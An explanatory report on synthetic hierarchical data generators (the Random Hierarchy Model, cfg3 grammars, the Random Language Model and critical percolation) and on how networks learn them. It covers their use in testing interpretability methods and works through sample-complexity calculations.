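# Training networks on synthetic data with a known hierarchy: probabilistic grammars, the Random Hierarchy Model and their use in testing interpretability methods

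## Why researchers train networks on data whose hidden structure is known

Hierarchical synthetic data are strings or images that a program generates from the top down. The program starts with one hidden symbol, replaces it with several others, replaces each of those in turn, and stops when only observable symbols remain. A neural network trains only on the finished strings or images, while the researcher keeps a full record of the hidden symbols behind each one. Deep learning theorists use such data to study why networks can learn from so few examples. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, use them to check their methods.

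When a language model is trained on natural text, researchers have no known structure to check their interpretations against. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts those numbers encode. Suppose a method links some pattern of activations to legal language. The pattern might equally track formal style, long sentences, or something for which nobody has a word. Researchers can't mark the finding right or wrong, because nobody can list the hidden causes of natural text, still less the ones that a particular model has picked up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call this lack of ground truth a key challenge for one popular family of methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks whether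 researchers can develop more networks with known explanations, against which to validate techniques.

One way to check an interpretability method against a known answer is to build the network by hand. Tracr compiles a human-readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so researchers know the algorithm inside from the start. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from such networks may not carry over to networks trained in the ordinary way. The alternative is to train the network as usual and control the data. However, knowing what generated the data doesn't tell researchers what the network does with it. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that score how much each input matters to an output, pairs its synthetic data with handcrafted models because an imperfectly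 trained model may not follow the rules that produced its training set.

### A small grammar

Researchers usually generate hierarchical data with a generative grammar, a tool from linguistics. A grammar consists of hidden symbols (also called latent symbols or nonterminals), observable symbols (tokens or terminals) and production rules, which specify how symbols may be replaced. *Random Language Model* (DeGiuli, 2018) gives an example with one hidden symbol, S, and three rules: S can become SS, (S) or (). Applying these rules repeatedly produces all well-formed strings of parentheses and no other strings. The grammar is context-free, which means that each rule replaces a single hidden symbol regardless of the symbols next to it. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) also assigns each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for a given hidden symbol add up to one.

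A grammar small enough to write out in full will serve as the running example. Its root symbol is a label, 1 or 2. Its latent symbols are x, y and z, and its tokens are a, b and c. Every symbol has two rules, and all choices, including that of the label, are equally likely:

- 1 becomes xy or zx
- 2 becomes yz or xx
- x becomes aa or ab
- y becomes bc or cb
- z becomes ca or cc

To generate a string, draw a label, say 1. Draw one of its rules, say xy. Then replace x with ab and y with cb. The result is abcb, and the record of the replacements is its derivation tree:

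```
level 2             1
                  /   \
level 1          x     y
                / \   / \
level 0        a   b c   b
```

Level numbers increase upwards from the tokens, which are at level 0. Generating a string requires choosing a label, a rule for that label and a rule for each of the two latent symbols. Each choice has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 derivations. Each derivation produces a different string, so the grammar generates 16 strings, each with probability 1/16, out of the 81 possible four-token strings from a three-letter alphabet.

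| Label | Level 1 | Strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | xy | aabc, aacb, abbc, abcb |
| 1 | zx | caaa, caab, ccaa, ccab |
| 2 | yz | bcca, bccc, cbca, cbcc |
| 2 | xx | aaaa, aaab, abaa, abab |

The pairs aa and ab are synonyms because both come from x, so exchanging one for the other never changes anything higher in the tree. The pairs xy and zx are synonyms one level up. But surface resemblance is a poor guide to the label. Changing the first token of caaa gives aaaa, which changes the label from 1 to 2.

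No weighted sum of the tokens can separate the two labels either, so a network has to combine tokens in a more complex way. Take the label-1 strings caaa and abcb, and the label-2 strings aaab and cbca. Each pair has one a and one c in both the first and third places, and one a and one b in both the second and fourth. A weighted sum gives each token in each place a fixed weight, so the two pairs must have the same total. It therefore cannot put both label-1 strings above a threshold and both label-2 strings below it.

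A network can find the label by going back up the tree, turning each pair of tokens into x, y or z and then reading the label off the two latent symbols. It can also memorize a table of 16 entries, without using x, y or z. Both methods give perfect answers. A researcher knows from the grammar which latent symbols lie behind each string, but has to examine the network to find out whether it represents them.

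### Two kinds of hierarchy

The tree above is a compositional hierarchy, which relates a whole to its parts. Images have the same kind of structure. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, describe a picture that contains a face, which contains a mouth and eyes, which consist of edges. A taxonomic hierarchy instead relates classes to subclasses, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example of a golden retriever, which is a type of dog, which is a type of animal. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, label the compositional relation HAS-A and the taxonomic one IS-A.

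The difference affects what a network could usefully represent. In a taxonomy, the lower category determines the higher one, since every golden retriever is a dog, and all the categories on the path apply to the same object. In the small grammar, x occurs under both labels, so finding an x does not determine the root. The latent symbols of a single string also cover different parts of it. For example, x may cover the first two tokens and y the last two, while the label covers all four. A method that works well on nested categories may therefore still fail to find parts and wholes. PCFGs model the compositional kind of hierarchy. Brill and Carlson note that models of the taxonomic kind have been studied less, and they built theirs to help fill the gap.

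### Flat data and the methods under test

Most synthetic tests of interpretability methods began with data that had no hierarchy. In a flat attribute toy, this report's term for such a test, each data point is a list of attributes that switch on and off independently. In the best-known version, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress such a list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe toy experiments in this area with fewer than ten independent features, where a feature is a property that a network represents.

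Elhage and colleagues built the toy model to study superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, the network cannot give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it arranges the five directions as a pentagon, which leaves some interference between them. Because the experimenter chose the features, superposition in the toy model can be measured exactly, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out for a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Exact measurement isn't possible in a real model, because its features are unknown. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The toy model also serves as a test with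 a known answer, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check whether a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms recovers the right ones.

Three methods recur in experiments on hierarchical data. One is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a variable that the researcher already knows, such as whether the first latent symbol is x. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to read out from the activations, but not that the network computed it or uses it. In the small grammar, a weighted sum of the raw tokens already identifies x, because x is the only latent symbol whose pairs begin with a. The label is a harder test, since no weighted sum of the raw tokens identifies it. Brill and Carlson therefore fitted probes to the raw input as well as to each layer of their network, and compared the errors.

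A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will match one feature, and they don't need to list the variables in advance. The dictionary's units are called latent units here to distinguish them from the latent symbols of a grammar.

The problem of not knowing a network's true features is also clearest with SAEs. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs by indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the scores in the standard suite, two of which measure how deleting selected latent units affects probes. When Chanin trained four SAEs on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b and deleted 500 latent units at a time, both scores fell as training went on, as if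 an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin attributes this to flaws in the scores, not the SAEs. If the true features had been known, they could have been compared with the SAE's dictionary directly.

Probes and SAEs describe what activations contain. An intervention tests whether the network uses that information. The researcher changes an activation in the middle of the computation and observes the output. Barez and colleagues describe a common form, in which the researcher adds or subtracts the direction that supposedly carries a concept. With a known grammar, the researcher can predict exactly how an intervention should affect the output. For example, the string aaaa comes from xx and has label 2. If the network computes with latent symbols, replacing its internal state for the first x with the state for z should change the answer to 1, because zx belongs to label 1. Replacing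 the state for aa with the state for ab should leave the answer unchanged. A network that had memorized the table would not be expected to behave this way.

### Where the generators came from

Theorists were interested in such data before interpretability researchers used it. They wanted to explain how networks can learn from relatively few examples. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Cagnetta and colleagues cite ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million images with an estimated 50 effective dimensions. That is far too few images to learn an arbitrary task of that size, yet networks learn from them. Learnable data must therefore have some hidden structure, as Favero (2025) argues in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, and a tree of parts and wholes is a leading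 candidate.

Mossel (2016), in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, borrowed a tree model from evolutionary biology. A string like a stretch of DNA sits at the root, and each child copies each letter of its parent with probability λ and otherwise draws a letter at random. The data points are the strings at the leaves, and a label such as "dog" covers a whole branch, so the hierarchy is taxonomic. Mossel proved that depth can be necessary for labelling such data. If each node has d children and dλ² is below 1, algorithms that use only simple summary statistics of the labelled examples barely beat guessing when the tree is tall. If dλ is above 1 by some margin, the alphabet is large and the strings are long enough, an efficient algorithm can reconstruct the tree and label the leaves correctly, provided that the labelled examples represent each label well. With three children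 and λ = 1/2, dλ² is 0.75 and dλ is 1.5, so the simple algorithms fail where the deeper one can succeed. Mossel did not offer these models as realistic accounts of images or language.

In *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018) extended this work by putting the tree inside each data point. In their model, a label generates a tiny image whose "pixels" are categories such as sky or grass. Each pixel then generates a patch of lower-level categories such as edges and corners, and so on down to real pixels. Their algorithm reverses this process one layer at a time by grouping patches that come from the same category. They proved that it works under strong assumptions, including that no patch can come from two different categories, which is also true of the small grammar. On CIFAR, a set of small photographs that surely breaks these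 assumptions, the algorithm came close to the performance of an ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images.

DeGiuli, a physicist, asked what a typical grammar looks like. Instead of writing rules, DeGiuli drew the weights of all possible rules at random and varied how unequal they were. When the weights are nearly equal, the sentences are indistinguishable from noise. Once the weights become unequal enough, the entropy of the text (a measure of its unpredictability) begins to drop and structure appears. In *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026) found that this change happens in steps for grammars with very many hidden symbols. Symbols with the same parent first become correlated, then some symbols become more common than others, and the entropy collapses only after that.

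The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each data point a regular tree, as in the image model, and draws the rules at random, as in the random grammars. An RHM with two levels could produce the small grammar above. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to predict the root label. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) used RHM data for a task closer to that of a language model, predicting the last token from those before it.

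Researchers who work with these generators have to settle two questions. The first is whether the tree's depth and rules determine how many examples a network needs, which levels it learns first and what it ends up representing. The second is whether sound interpretability methods are easier to tell from unsound ones on data with a known tree than on flat data.

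## How the generators are built and what each one controls

Generators of hierarchical data differ in whether every string has the same tree shape and whether a string can have more than one tree. Both properties affect how hard the latent symbols are to recover and how precisely a researcher can say what a perfect network would do. The Random Hierarchy Model is the simplest case because its trees all have the same shape and each string has only one tree.

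### The Random Hierarchy Model

Five numbers define an RHM: the number of classes n_c, the depth L, the branching number s, the vocabulary size v and the number of rules per symbol m. The root is one of n_c class labels, and every level below it has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Each label or symbol above the token level has m rules, each of which replaces it with s symbols from the level below. The generator picks among these m rules with equal probability. Each level multiplies the length by s, so every string has d = s^L tokens.

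The word "random" refers to the rules, which the program draws once, before it generates any data. Cagnetta and colleagues choose uniformly among all ways of assigning groups of s symbols to parents, on the condition that no group belongs to two parents. Only v^s groups exist at each level, and each of the v parents needs m of them, so mv can't exceed v^s. At the top of the tree, m·n_c can't exceed v^s either. The small grammar meets both conditions, because x, y and z use six of the nine possible pairs of tokens, and the two labels use four of the nine possible pairs of latent symbols.

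No two parents share a group, so a string determines its tree and a perfect classifier makes no errors. If the task is to predict a missing token, the best answer is usually a set of probabilities, which belief propagation can compute exactly.

The number of strings also follows from the construction. The program makes one choice at each node that isn't a token, and there are 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) = (d − 1)/(s − 1) such nodes. Each choice has m options, so the grammar generates n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)) strings. The small grammar has n_c = 2, m = 2, s = 2 and d = 4, which gives 2 × 2³ = 16, as in the list of its strings. The number grows very quickly with depth. A grammar with four levels, branching factor s = 2, ten labels, ten symbols per level and ten rules per symbol generates 10^16 strings of 16 tokens.

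That last example is a special case, because 10^16 is also the number of all possible strings of 16 tokens from a ten-letter alphabet. Whenever m = v^(s−1) and n_c = v, the rules use every available group and every string is grammatical. The labels still depend on the hidden tree, so a network can learn to classify. But all strings are equally likely, so earlier tokens contain no information about the next one. Experiments on next-token prediction therefore need a smaller m, which makes some strings impossible. In the small grammar, the bottom rules use 2/3 of the available pairs and the top rules use 4/9. A string needs a permitted pair at both bottom nodes and at the top node, so the share of strings that are grammatical is 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/9 = 16/81.

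Random rules also create unintended correlations between single tokens and the label. In the small grammar, four of the six strings that begin with *c* have label 1, both strings that begin with *b* have label 2, and strings that begin with *a* are evenly split. These correlations determine how many examples a network needs.

Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the RHM lacks three other properties that theorists have used to explain why learning is possible. The data needn't lie on a low-dimensional surface, since some settings generate every possible string. The label isn't a smooth function of the input, since changing one token can change the label, and it depends on all the tokens rather than on a few weighted sums of them. If a network learns an RHM from few examples, these properties can't explain its success.

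### Blank positions

Parts of an image can move slightly without changing what it shows. The RHM doesn't capture this, because every position contains an informative token. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds this property by introducing a blank symbol. In its Sparse RHM, each of the s symbols that a rule produces gets a block of s₀ + 1 positions. The symbol occupies one position at random, and blanks fill the other s₀. At the next level down, each blank expands into a patch containing only blanks.

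With s₀ = 1, the string abcb from the small grammar could become:

```
level 2   1
level 1   x     .     .     y
level 0   a..b  ....  ....  .cb.
```

The input now has 16 positions, and four of them are informative. In general, the input length is (s(s₀ + 1))^L, while the number of informative tokens remains s^L. The informative fraction is therefore (s₀ + 1)^(−L), which shrinks quickly with depth.

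The blanks multiply the number of inputs without changing the task. In this example, each expansion places two symbols with two possible positions each, which gives four layouts. With three expansions, abcb has 4³ = 64 layouts, all with label 1. In a second variant, the s symbols can occupy any positions in the combined patch as long as they stay in order, which gives six layouts per expansion and 216 in total. Tomasini and Wyart regard these movements as discrete versions of the smooth deformations that leave a photograph's content unchanged. A researcher can therefore test separately whether a network ignores swapped synonyms and whether it ignores changes of position.

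### Rules of different lengths

In both versions of the RHM, the boundaries between groups are always in the same places. For example, the first two tokens in the small grammar always share a parent. In natural sentences, the boundaries vary. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built grammars in which the boundaries also move, so a network has to infer which tokens belong together.

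Allen-Zhu and Li's main family of grammars, cfg3, has seven levels of symbols, including the root and the tokens, so generating a string takes six rounds of expansion. Each rule produces two or three symbols, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. Strings can therefore have between 2^6 = 64 and 3^6 = 729 tokens. In the five grammars they mainly use, the median length is between 238 and 307.

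These five grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root and differ mainly in the number of rules. The easiest, cfg3b, has two rules per symbol, and no rule contains the same symbol twice in a row. The next easiest, cfg3i, also has two rules per symbol but allows such repeats. The other three are progressively harder, with two or three rules per symbol in cfg3h, three in cfg3g, and three or four in cfg3f. Two other grammars have up to 27 or 81 symbols at a level and are easier to learn, because a larger vocabulary produces fewer accidental matches between rules.

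Accidental matches create local ambiguity, where a stretch of tokens fits more than one parent or can be divided in more than one way. In cfg3f, the symbol 8 can become 331, and 9 can become 33 or 11. A string that contains 3311 may therefore come from an 8 followed by something that begins with 1, or from two 9s. A reader who commits to the first match will often be wrong, and only later tokens can resolve the ambiguity.

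The standard solution is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The algorithm builds a table that records, for every stretch of the string and every hidden symbol, whether that symbol can produce that stretch. It starts with the shortest stretches, then checks whether any rule can divide each longer stretch into shorter ones already in the table. The string is grammatical if the root can produce all of it.

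Allen-Zhu and Li wanted grammars that require this procedure so that they would have a specific algorithm to look for inside a network. Matching brackets is too easy, since an adjacent opening and closing bracket must belong together. They also rejected a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their parse trees. Its sentences average 28 tokens and aren't very ambiguous, and a transformer with only about 100,000 parameters can learn them.

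A network can't realistically memorize the strings of cfg3f. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the grammar generates more than 10^80 strings, so a test string will almost never have appeared in training. Guessing won't work either, since there are more than 10^140 possible strings of 300 tokens or more. They also made an "implicit" version, in which each of the three tokens stands for a bag of observable words, 300 words in all. The bags can overlap, much as "run" can be a noun or a verb in English.

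Each cfg3 grammar is one fixed list of rules, so a result could depend on the particular list, and no formula relates the number of rules to the amount of ambiguity.

### Ambiguity as an adjustable setting

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) combines the random rules of the RHM with rules of two lengths. In its varying-tree RHM, each symbol has m₂ rules that produce pairs and m₃ rules that produce triples. As before, no two parents share a pair or a triple. With v symbols per level, there are v² possible pairs and v³ possible triples. If the grammar uses a fraction f of each, then m₂ = fv and m₃ = fv².

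The strings have between 2^L and 3^L tokens, with a typical length of 2.5^L if both types of rule are equally likely. Even with L = 2, there are 12 possible tree shapes. A string of five tokens, for example, could be a pair followed by a triple or a triple followed by a pair.

Every pair and every triple has at most one parent, but a string can still be ambiguous because a pair can occur inside a triple. Suppose one symbol can become abc. With probability f, some other symbol can become ab. The tokens abc might then come from a single parent, or they might be ab followed by the start of another group. Parley and colleagues compare this to "the complex houses", which a reader may take for a noun phrase until the rest of the sentence shows that "houses" is a verb.

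The whole string often resolves local ambiguity. Global ambiguity is more serious because the complete string has several valid trees with different root labels, so even a perfect classifier has to guess. Parley and colleagues estimate when this happens by counting the trees that compete with a typical tree of n expansions. The number of competing tree shapes grows roughly as 2^n, because each expansion could have produced two symbols or three. A competing shape is valid only if all n of its groups are permitted, which has probability f^n. The expected number of competing valid trees is therefore about (2f)^n. As the trees get deeper, this number shrinks towards zero if f is below 1/2 and grows rapidly if f is above 1/2.

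This is only an approximation, since it ignores rival trees that reuse parts of the true one. The crossover is also gradual in grammars of realistic size, and it disappears if the depth is fixed and the vocabulary is very large, because the number of tree shapes then limits how many labels can compete. Parley and colleagues therefore also calculated the ambiguity numerically and ran experiments well below the crossover, at f = 1/4, and above it, at f = 0.6 and 0.8.

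For this, Parley and colleagues used the inside algorithm, which fills in the same kind of table as before but stores probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The last entry gives the probability of the whole string under each possible root label. From these probabilities, a researcher can calculate the best guess and the lowest loss any classifier could reach. A simple implementation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the string's length, but by running many steps in parallel, they reached L = 6, where a typical string has about 244 tokens and roughly 10^38 possible tree shapes.

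### Unequal rules: the Random Language Model

In natural language, some constructions are far more common than others. The generators above don't reproduce this, because a symbol's rules of a given length are always equally likely. DeGiuli's Random Language Model, an ensemble of random grammars, mainly varies how much the rules differ in probability.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) describes the original construction in full. Each of N hidden symbols either becomes a token, with a fixed probability, or splits into two hidden symbols. Setting the probability of becoming a token just above one half gives large but finite trees, and the original simulations used strings of about 15 tokens on average. Each of the N³ possible splitting rules has a random weight whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(2ε), so a small ε makes the weights very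 unequal. In one version, the weights for each parent are rescaled to add up to one, which makes the model an ordinary PCFG and easy to sample from. The other version leaves the weights as they are, which simplifies the mathematics.

Physicists disagreed about whether the change from noise to structured text is a true phase transition, meaning an abrupt change at a definite point. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, argued that it isn't. They found that for a finite number of symbols, the average frequency of each hidden symbol, which depends on the probabilities of passing from parent to child, changes smoothly with ε. De Giuli reconciles this with the earlier simulations. An abrupt transition exists, but only in the limit where N grows and ε shrinks with x = ε·log N held fixed. Because the behaviour depends mainly on log N, simulations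 with a few dozen symbols approach this limit very slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues place the three steps from noise to structured text at x = 1, x = 1/2 and x = 1/8, with the entropy collapsing at x = 1/8.

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) adapts the model for experiments on transformers. It replaces the random tree shapes with a fixed binary tree and uses the same vocabulary of V symbols and the same rules at every level. The probability that symbol a becomes the pair bc is proportional to exp(βE), where E is drawn once for that rule from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ln V. When β = 0, all V² rules for a symbol are equally likely. As β increases, more of the probability goes to the rules with the largest E.

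The transition at β = 2 follows from a short calculation. If the random number is E = e·ln V, about V^(2 − e²/2) of a symbol's V² rules have a value near e, and each of them has weight V^(βe). Their combined weight, V^(2 − e²/2 + βe), is largest at e = β, so about V^(2 − β²/2) rules have most of the probability. This effective number of rules grows as a power of the vocabulary size V when β is below 2. Above 2 the exponent would be negative, so no rules with e = β exist, and a handful of extreme rules have nearly all the probability. For V = 48 and β = 1.2, the formula gives roughly 140 effective rules out of 2,304. Since x = 1/(2β²), β = 2 corresponds to x = 1/8.

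Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta call grammars below the transition dense and those above it sparse. This difference also affects whether networks learn the levels one at a time. In the Sparse RHM, "sparse" refers instead to blank positions.

Every parent in this model can produce every pair with at least a small probability, so any string is possible under any root, and even someone who knows all the rules cannot recover the tree with certainty. Researchers can still calculate exactly how predictable each token is. For strings of four tokens, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta sum over the hidden symbols to find the entropy of the last token given only its sibling, and given all three earlier tokens. These are the lowest losses a network can reach with each amount of context. A network whose loss is below the sibling-only value must therefore be using the first two tokens.

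### A taxonomy grown from clusters

All the generators above divide wholes into parts. Brill and Carlson's percolation model instead groups similar data points into classes and subclasses. Its data points are positions in a high-dimensional space, not strings, and the network must predict a number for each one.

The model takes its name from percolation theory, a branch of physics that studies how randomly filled sites on a grid form clusters. Above a critical density of filled sites, an infinite cluster appears. Brill and Carlson set the density exactly at this value. In high dimensions, the number of clusters of size n then falls off as n^(−5/2), so there are many small clusters and a few very large ones. The clusters contain almost no loops, so each one can be treated as a tree of neighbouring points.

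The model builds the hierarchy by adding the links between neighbouring points one by one in random order. Every new link joins two groups, and the model creates a latent variable for the merged group. If points 1 and 2 join first, the model creates a latent u that covers them. When point 3 joins them later, the model creates a latent w that covers all three, so anything that belongs to u also belongs to w.

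Each latent has a value drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each point has its own latent. A point's target is the sum of the values on its path, divided by the square root of the number of values. The target for point 1 is therefore (w + u + its own value)/√3, and the target for point 3 is (w + its own value)/√2. Points whose paths split low in the tree share most of their latents, so they tend to have similar targets.

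A grid in 100 dimensions would be impossible to simulate, so Brill and Carlson's program builds the clusters by adding points one at a time. Each new point starts a cluster with probability 1/3, and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to that cluster's size, which produces the required exponent of 5/2. The program then arranges the points of each cluster in a random circle, with every point as its own block. At each step, it picks a random point, links it to a random point in the next block around the circle, merges the two blocks and records a new latent. After n − 1 steps, the cluster's n points form a single tree. This takes time almost proportional to n, and Brill and Carlson prove that it gives the same distribution as adding the links of a random tree in random order. Finally, the program places the points in space by a random walk along the tree, so that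 linked points are close together.

The resulting hierarchies are much deeper than those of the grammars. A point in a cluster of size n has, on average, about √(πn/2) mergers above it, or about 560 in Brill and Carlson's dataset of a single cluster with 200,000 points.

The model has no exact formula for the best possible score. Brill and Carlson estimate it by giving each point the target of its nearest neighbour in the full dataset. On the single cluster, this method and their trained network each explain 94% of the variation in the targets. On a dataset with many clusters, the method explains 86% and the network 88%, so the estimate is not a strict upper limit.

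### What the generators have in common

| Generator | Tree | Ambiguity | Rule frequencies | Hierarchy | Known optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHM | Fixed | None | Equal | Compositional | No label errors; belief propagation for missing tokens |
| Sparse RHM | Fixed, with blanks in varying places | None | Equal | Compositional | No label errors |
| cfg3 | Varying | Local | Equal | Compositional | Dynamic programming |
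| Varying-tree RHM | Varying | Set by f | Equal within each rule length | Compositional | Inside algorithm |
| Layered Random Language Model | Fixed (varying in the original) | Any string possible under any root | Unequal, set by β | Compositional | Exact entropies |
| Critical percolation | Varying | None; each point has one path | No rules; power-law cluster sizes | Taxonomic | Nearest-neighbour estimate |

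All five grammars are context-free, so once a rule has produced two symbols, each expands independently of the other. In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", which is in a different branch of the tree. A context-free grammar can enforce this only through a common ancestor, for instance with separate symbols for singular and plural sentences. Giorlandino and colleagues interpret an increase in the number of hidden symbols as the addition of grammatical features such as case, tense and gender. But the symbols in these generators are arbitrary labels, with no number or gender for another branch to match.

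Context-sensitive grammars allow a rule to depend on neighbouring symbols. Nakaishi and Hukushima suggested that random language models would need this dependence to have a true phase transition. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built such a model and found a transition in simulations, even when the rules refer only to a context of fixed length.

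Most of the grammars also stop after a fixed number of levels, so they lack the unlimited recursion that lets English speakers put a clause inside a clause inside another clause. The exceptions are the parenthesis grammar, which can nest brackets to any depth, and the original Random Language Model. Parley and colleagues list uniform depth as a limitation of their model.

None of the generators produces strings with meaning in the ordinary sense. A latent symbol doesn't refer to anything outside the string, and no string is true or false. Parley and colleagues suggest that a latent symbol can still stand for an abstract idea, because many different strings can express it.

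## How many examples and how much depth a network needs

A network trained to classify RHM strings can discover the latent symbols without being given them, because all the groups of tokens that a given latent symbol can produce have the same statistical relation to the label. The strength of that relation determines how many examples the network needs.

### Finding synonyms by counting

Suppose a learner has all 16 strings of the small grammar and counts how often each opening pair of tokens occurs with each label:

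| First pair | Strings with label 1 | Strings with label 2 | Share with label 1 | Hidden parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | x |
| ab | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | x |
| bc | 0 | 2 | 0 | y |
| cb | 0 | 2 | 0 | y |
| ca | 2 | 0 | 1 | z |
| cc | 2 | 0 | 1 | z |

Grouping the six pairs by share gives three sets, one for each of the parents x, y and z. Synonyms have equal shares because the label affects the first two tokens only through their parent. Once the generator has chosen x, it picks aa or ab with the same probabilities whatever the label is. Counting the closing pairs gives the same three sets with different shares. The pairs bc and cb always occur with label 1, aa and ab do so half the time, and ca and cc never do.

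The learner can now replace each pair with a name for its set. This turns the 16 strings into four distinct strings (xy, zx, yz and xx), each with only one label. In a deeper grammar, the learner would repeat the count on the shortened strings, and each round would divide their length by s.

Counting can also mislead when two different latent symbols happen to occur equally often with every label, because their pairs then look like synonyms. This is unlikely when the rules are random and there are many labels, but a researcher can arrange it on purpose, as in a control experiment described below.

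### How many examples the counts require

A training set contains only a sample of the strings, so the counts fluctuate by chance. The learner can tell synonyms from other groups only if the true differences between groups (the signal) are larger than these fluctuations (the noise). Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the size of both the signal and the noise.

For the signal, take one label and one position in the string where a group of s tokens can stand. On the way down from the label to that position, the generator chooses one rule at each of L levels, with m options each time. That makes m^L equally likely paths. They lead to mv possible groups of tokens, so each group is at the end of m^L/(mv) paths on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies around this average by roughly its square root. The relative size of the signal is therefore

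(m^L/(mv))^(−1/2).

For the noise, suppose the training set has P examples. They are spread over n_c labels and mv groups, so about P/(n_c·m·v) examples combine a given label with a given group. This count also fluctuates by roughly its square root, and the relative size of the noise is

(P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2).

The signal equals the noise when P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(mv). The factor mv cancels, which leaves

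P* = n_c·m^L.

The vocabulary size therefore doesn't matter, except that it limits how large m can be.

Suppose a grammar has three levels, with eight labels, eight symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, each producing a pair of symbols (n_c = v = m = 8, s = 2, L = 3). It generates 8^8, or about 16.8 million, strings of eight tokens. A label has 8³ = 512 paths to a given position, spread over 64 pairs, for an average of eight paths per pair. The signal is 1/√8, or about 35%, so seeing a particular pair typically changes the probability of a given label from 12.5% to about 8% or 17%.

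With 512 training examples, each combination of label and pair occurs about once, and the noise is about 100%. With 4,096 examples, each occurs about eight times, and the noise falls to 35%, the same as the signal. P* is therefore 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible strings.

The required number of examples, P*, grows as a power of the string length, d. Since d = s^L, the factor m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), which is d³ in this example. Adding a fourth level doubles the string length and multiplies P* by eight, to 32,768, while the number of possible strings rises to about 280 trillion.

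The derivation treats the generator's choices as independent. A fuller calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues gives the same result when m and n_c are large. The small grammar is far from this limit, and the formula gives P* = 8 for it, which is half of its strings.

The lowest level of the tree is the hardest to learn. Once the learner has replaced groups of tokens with their parents, the remaining problem is an RHM with one fewer level, which requires only n_c·m^(L−1) examples. In the worked example, the successive requirements are 4,096, 512 and 64, so a training set large enough for the first step is more than large enough for the others.

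### How gradient descent does the counting

Gradient descent, the standard training method, has an effect similar to keeping a table of counts. Cagnetta and colleagues demonstrate this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, which receives only the first group of tokens, has a separate input for every possible group, and starts with an output of zero. The first training step changes the weights for a group by an amount that depends on the difference between how often the group occurred with each label and how often it would have if it were spread evenly over the labels. With enough data, synonyms have nearly equal counts and receive nearly equal changes, so the hidden layer responds to them in the same way. When they trained such networks, this happened at around P* examples for various values of L, v and n_c.

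Pooling the counts from every position in the string, as convolutional networks do, doesn't reduce the number of examples a network needs, because averaging over positions shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

Comparing groups on all n_c labels at once reduces the number of examples needed, because over many labels the differences between non-synonyms add up faster than the noise does. An algorithm that clusters groups this way needs only about √n_c·m^L examples, or roughly 1,450 in the worked example. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed the advantage with a procedure that alternates single training steps with clustering. They left open whether ordinary training, which adjusts all layers together, can achieve the same.

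### Shallow, deep and lazy networks

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on convolutional networks whose structure matches the tree. Each of L hidden layers combines s neighbouring positions, and a final layer outputs the label. As the training set grew, the test error stayed high and then dropped steeply. They defined the sample complexity as the training set size at which the error falls below a tenth of the error from random guessing. The sample complexity closely followed n_c·m^L across grammars that differed in depth, vocabulary, number of rules and number of labels.

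Deep fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, learned the task without being given the grouping of the tokens, but they needed about s^L times as many examples. In the worked example, that would be about 33,000 examples, or only 0.2% of all strings. Once a network was deep enough, extra layers made little difference. Networks with L layers and networks with six layers had similar error curves.

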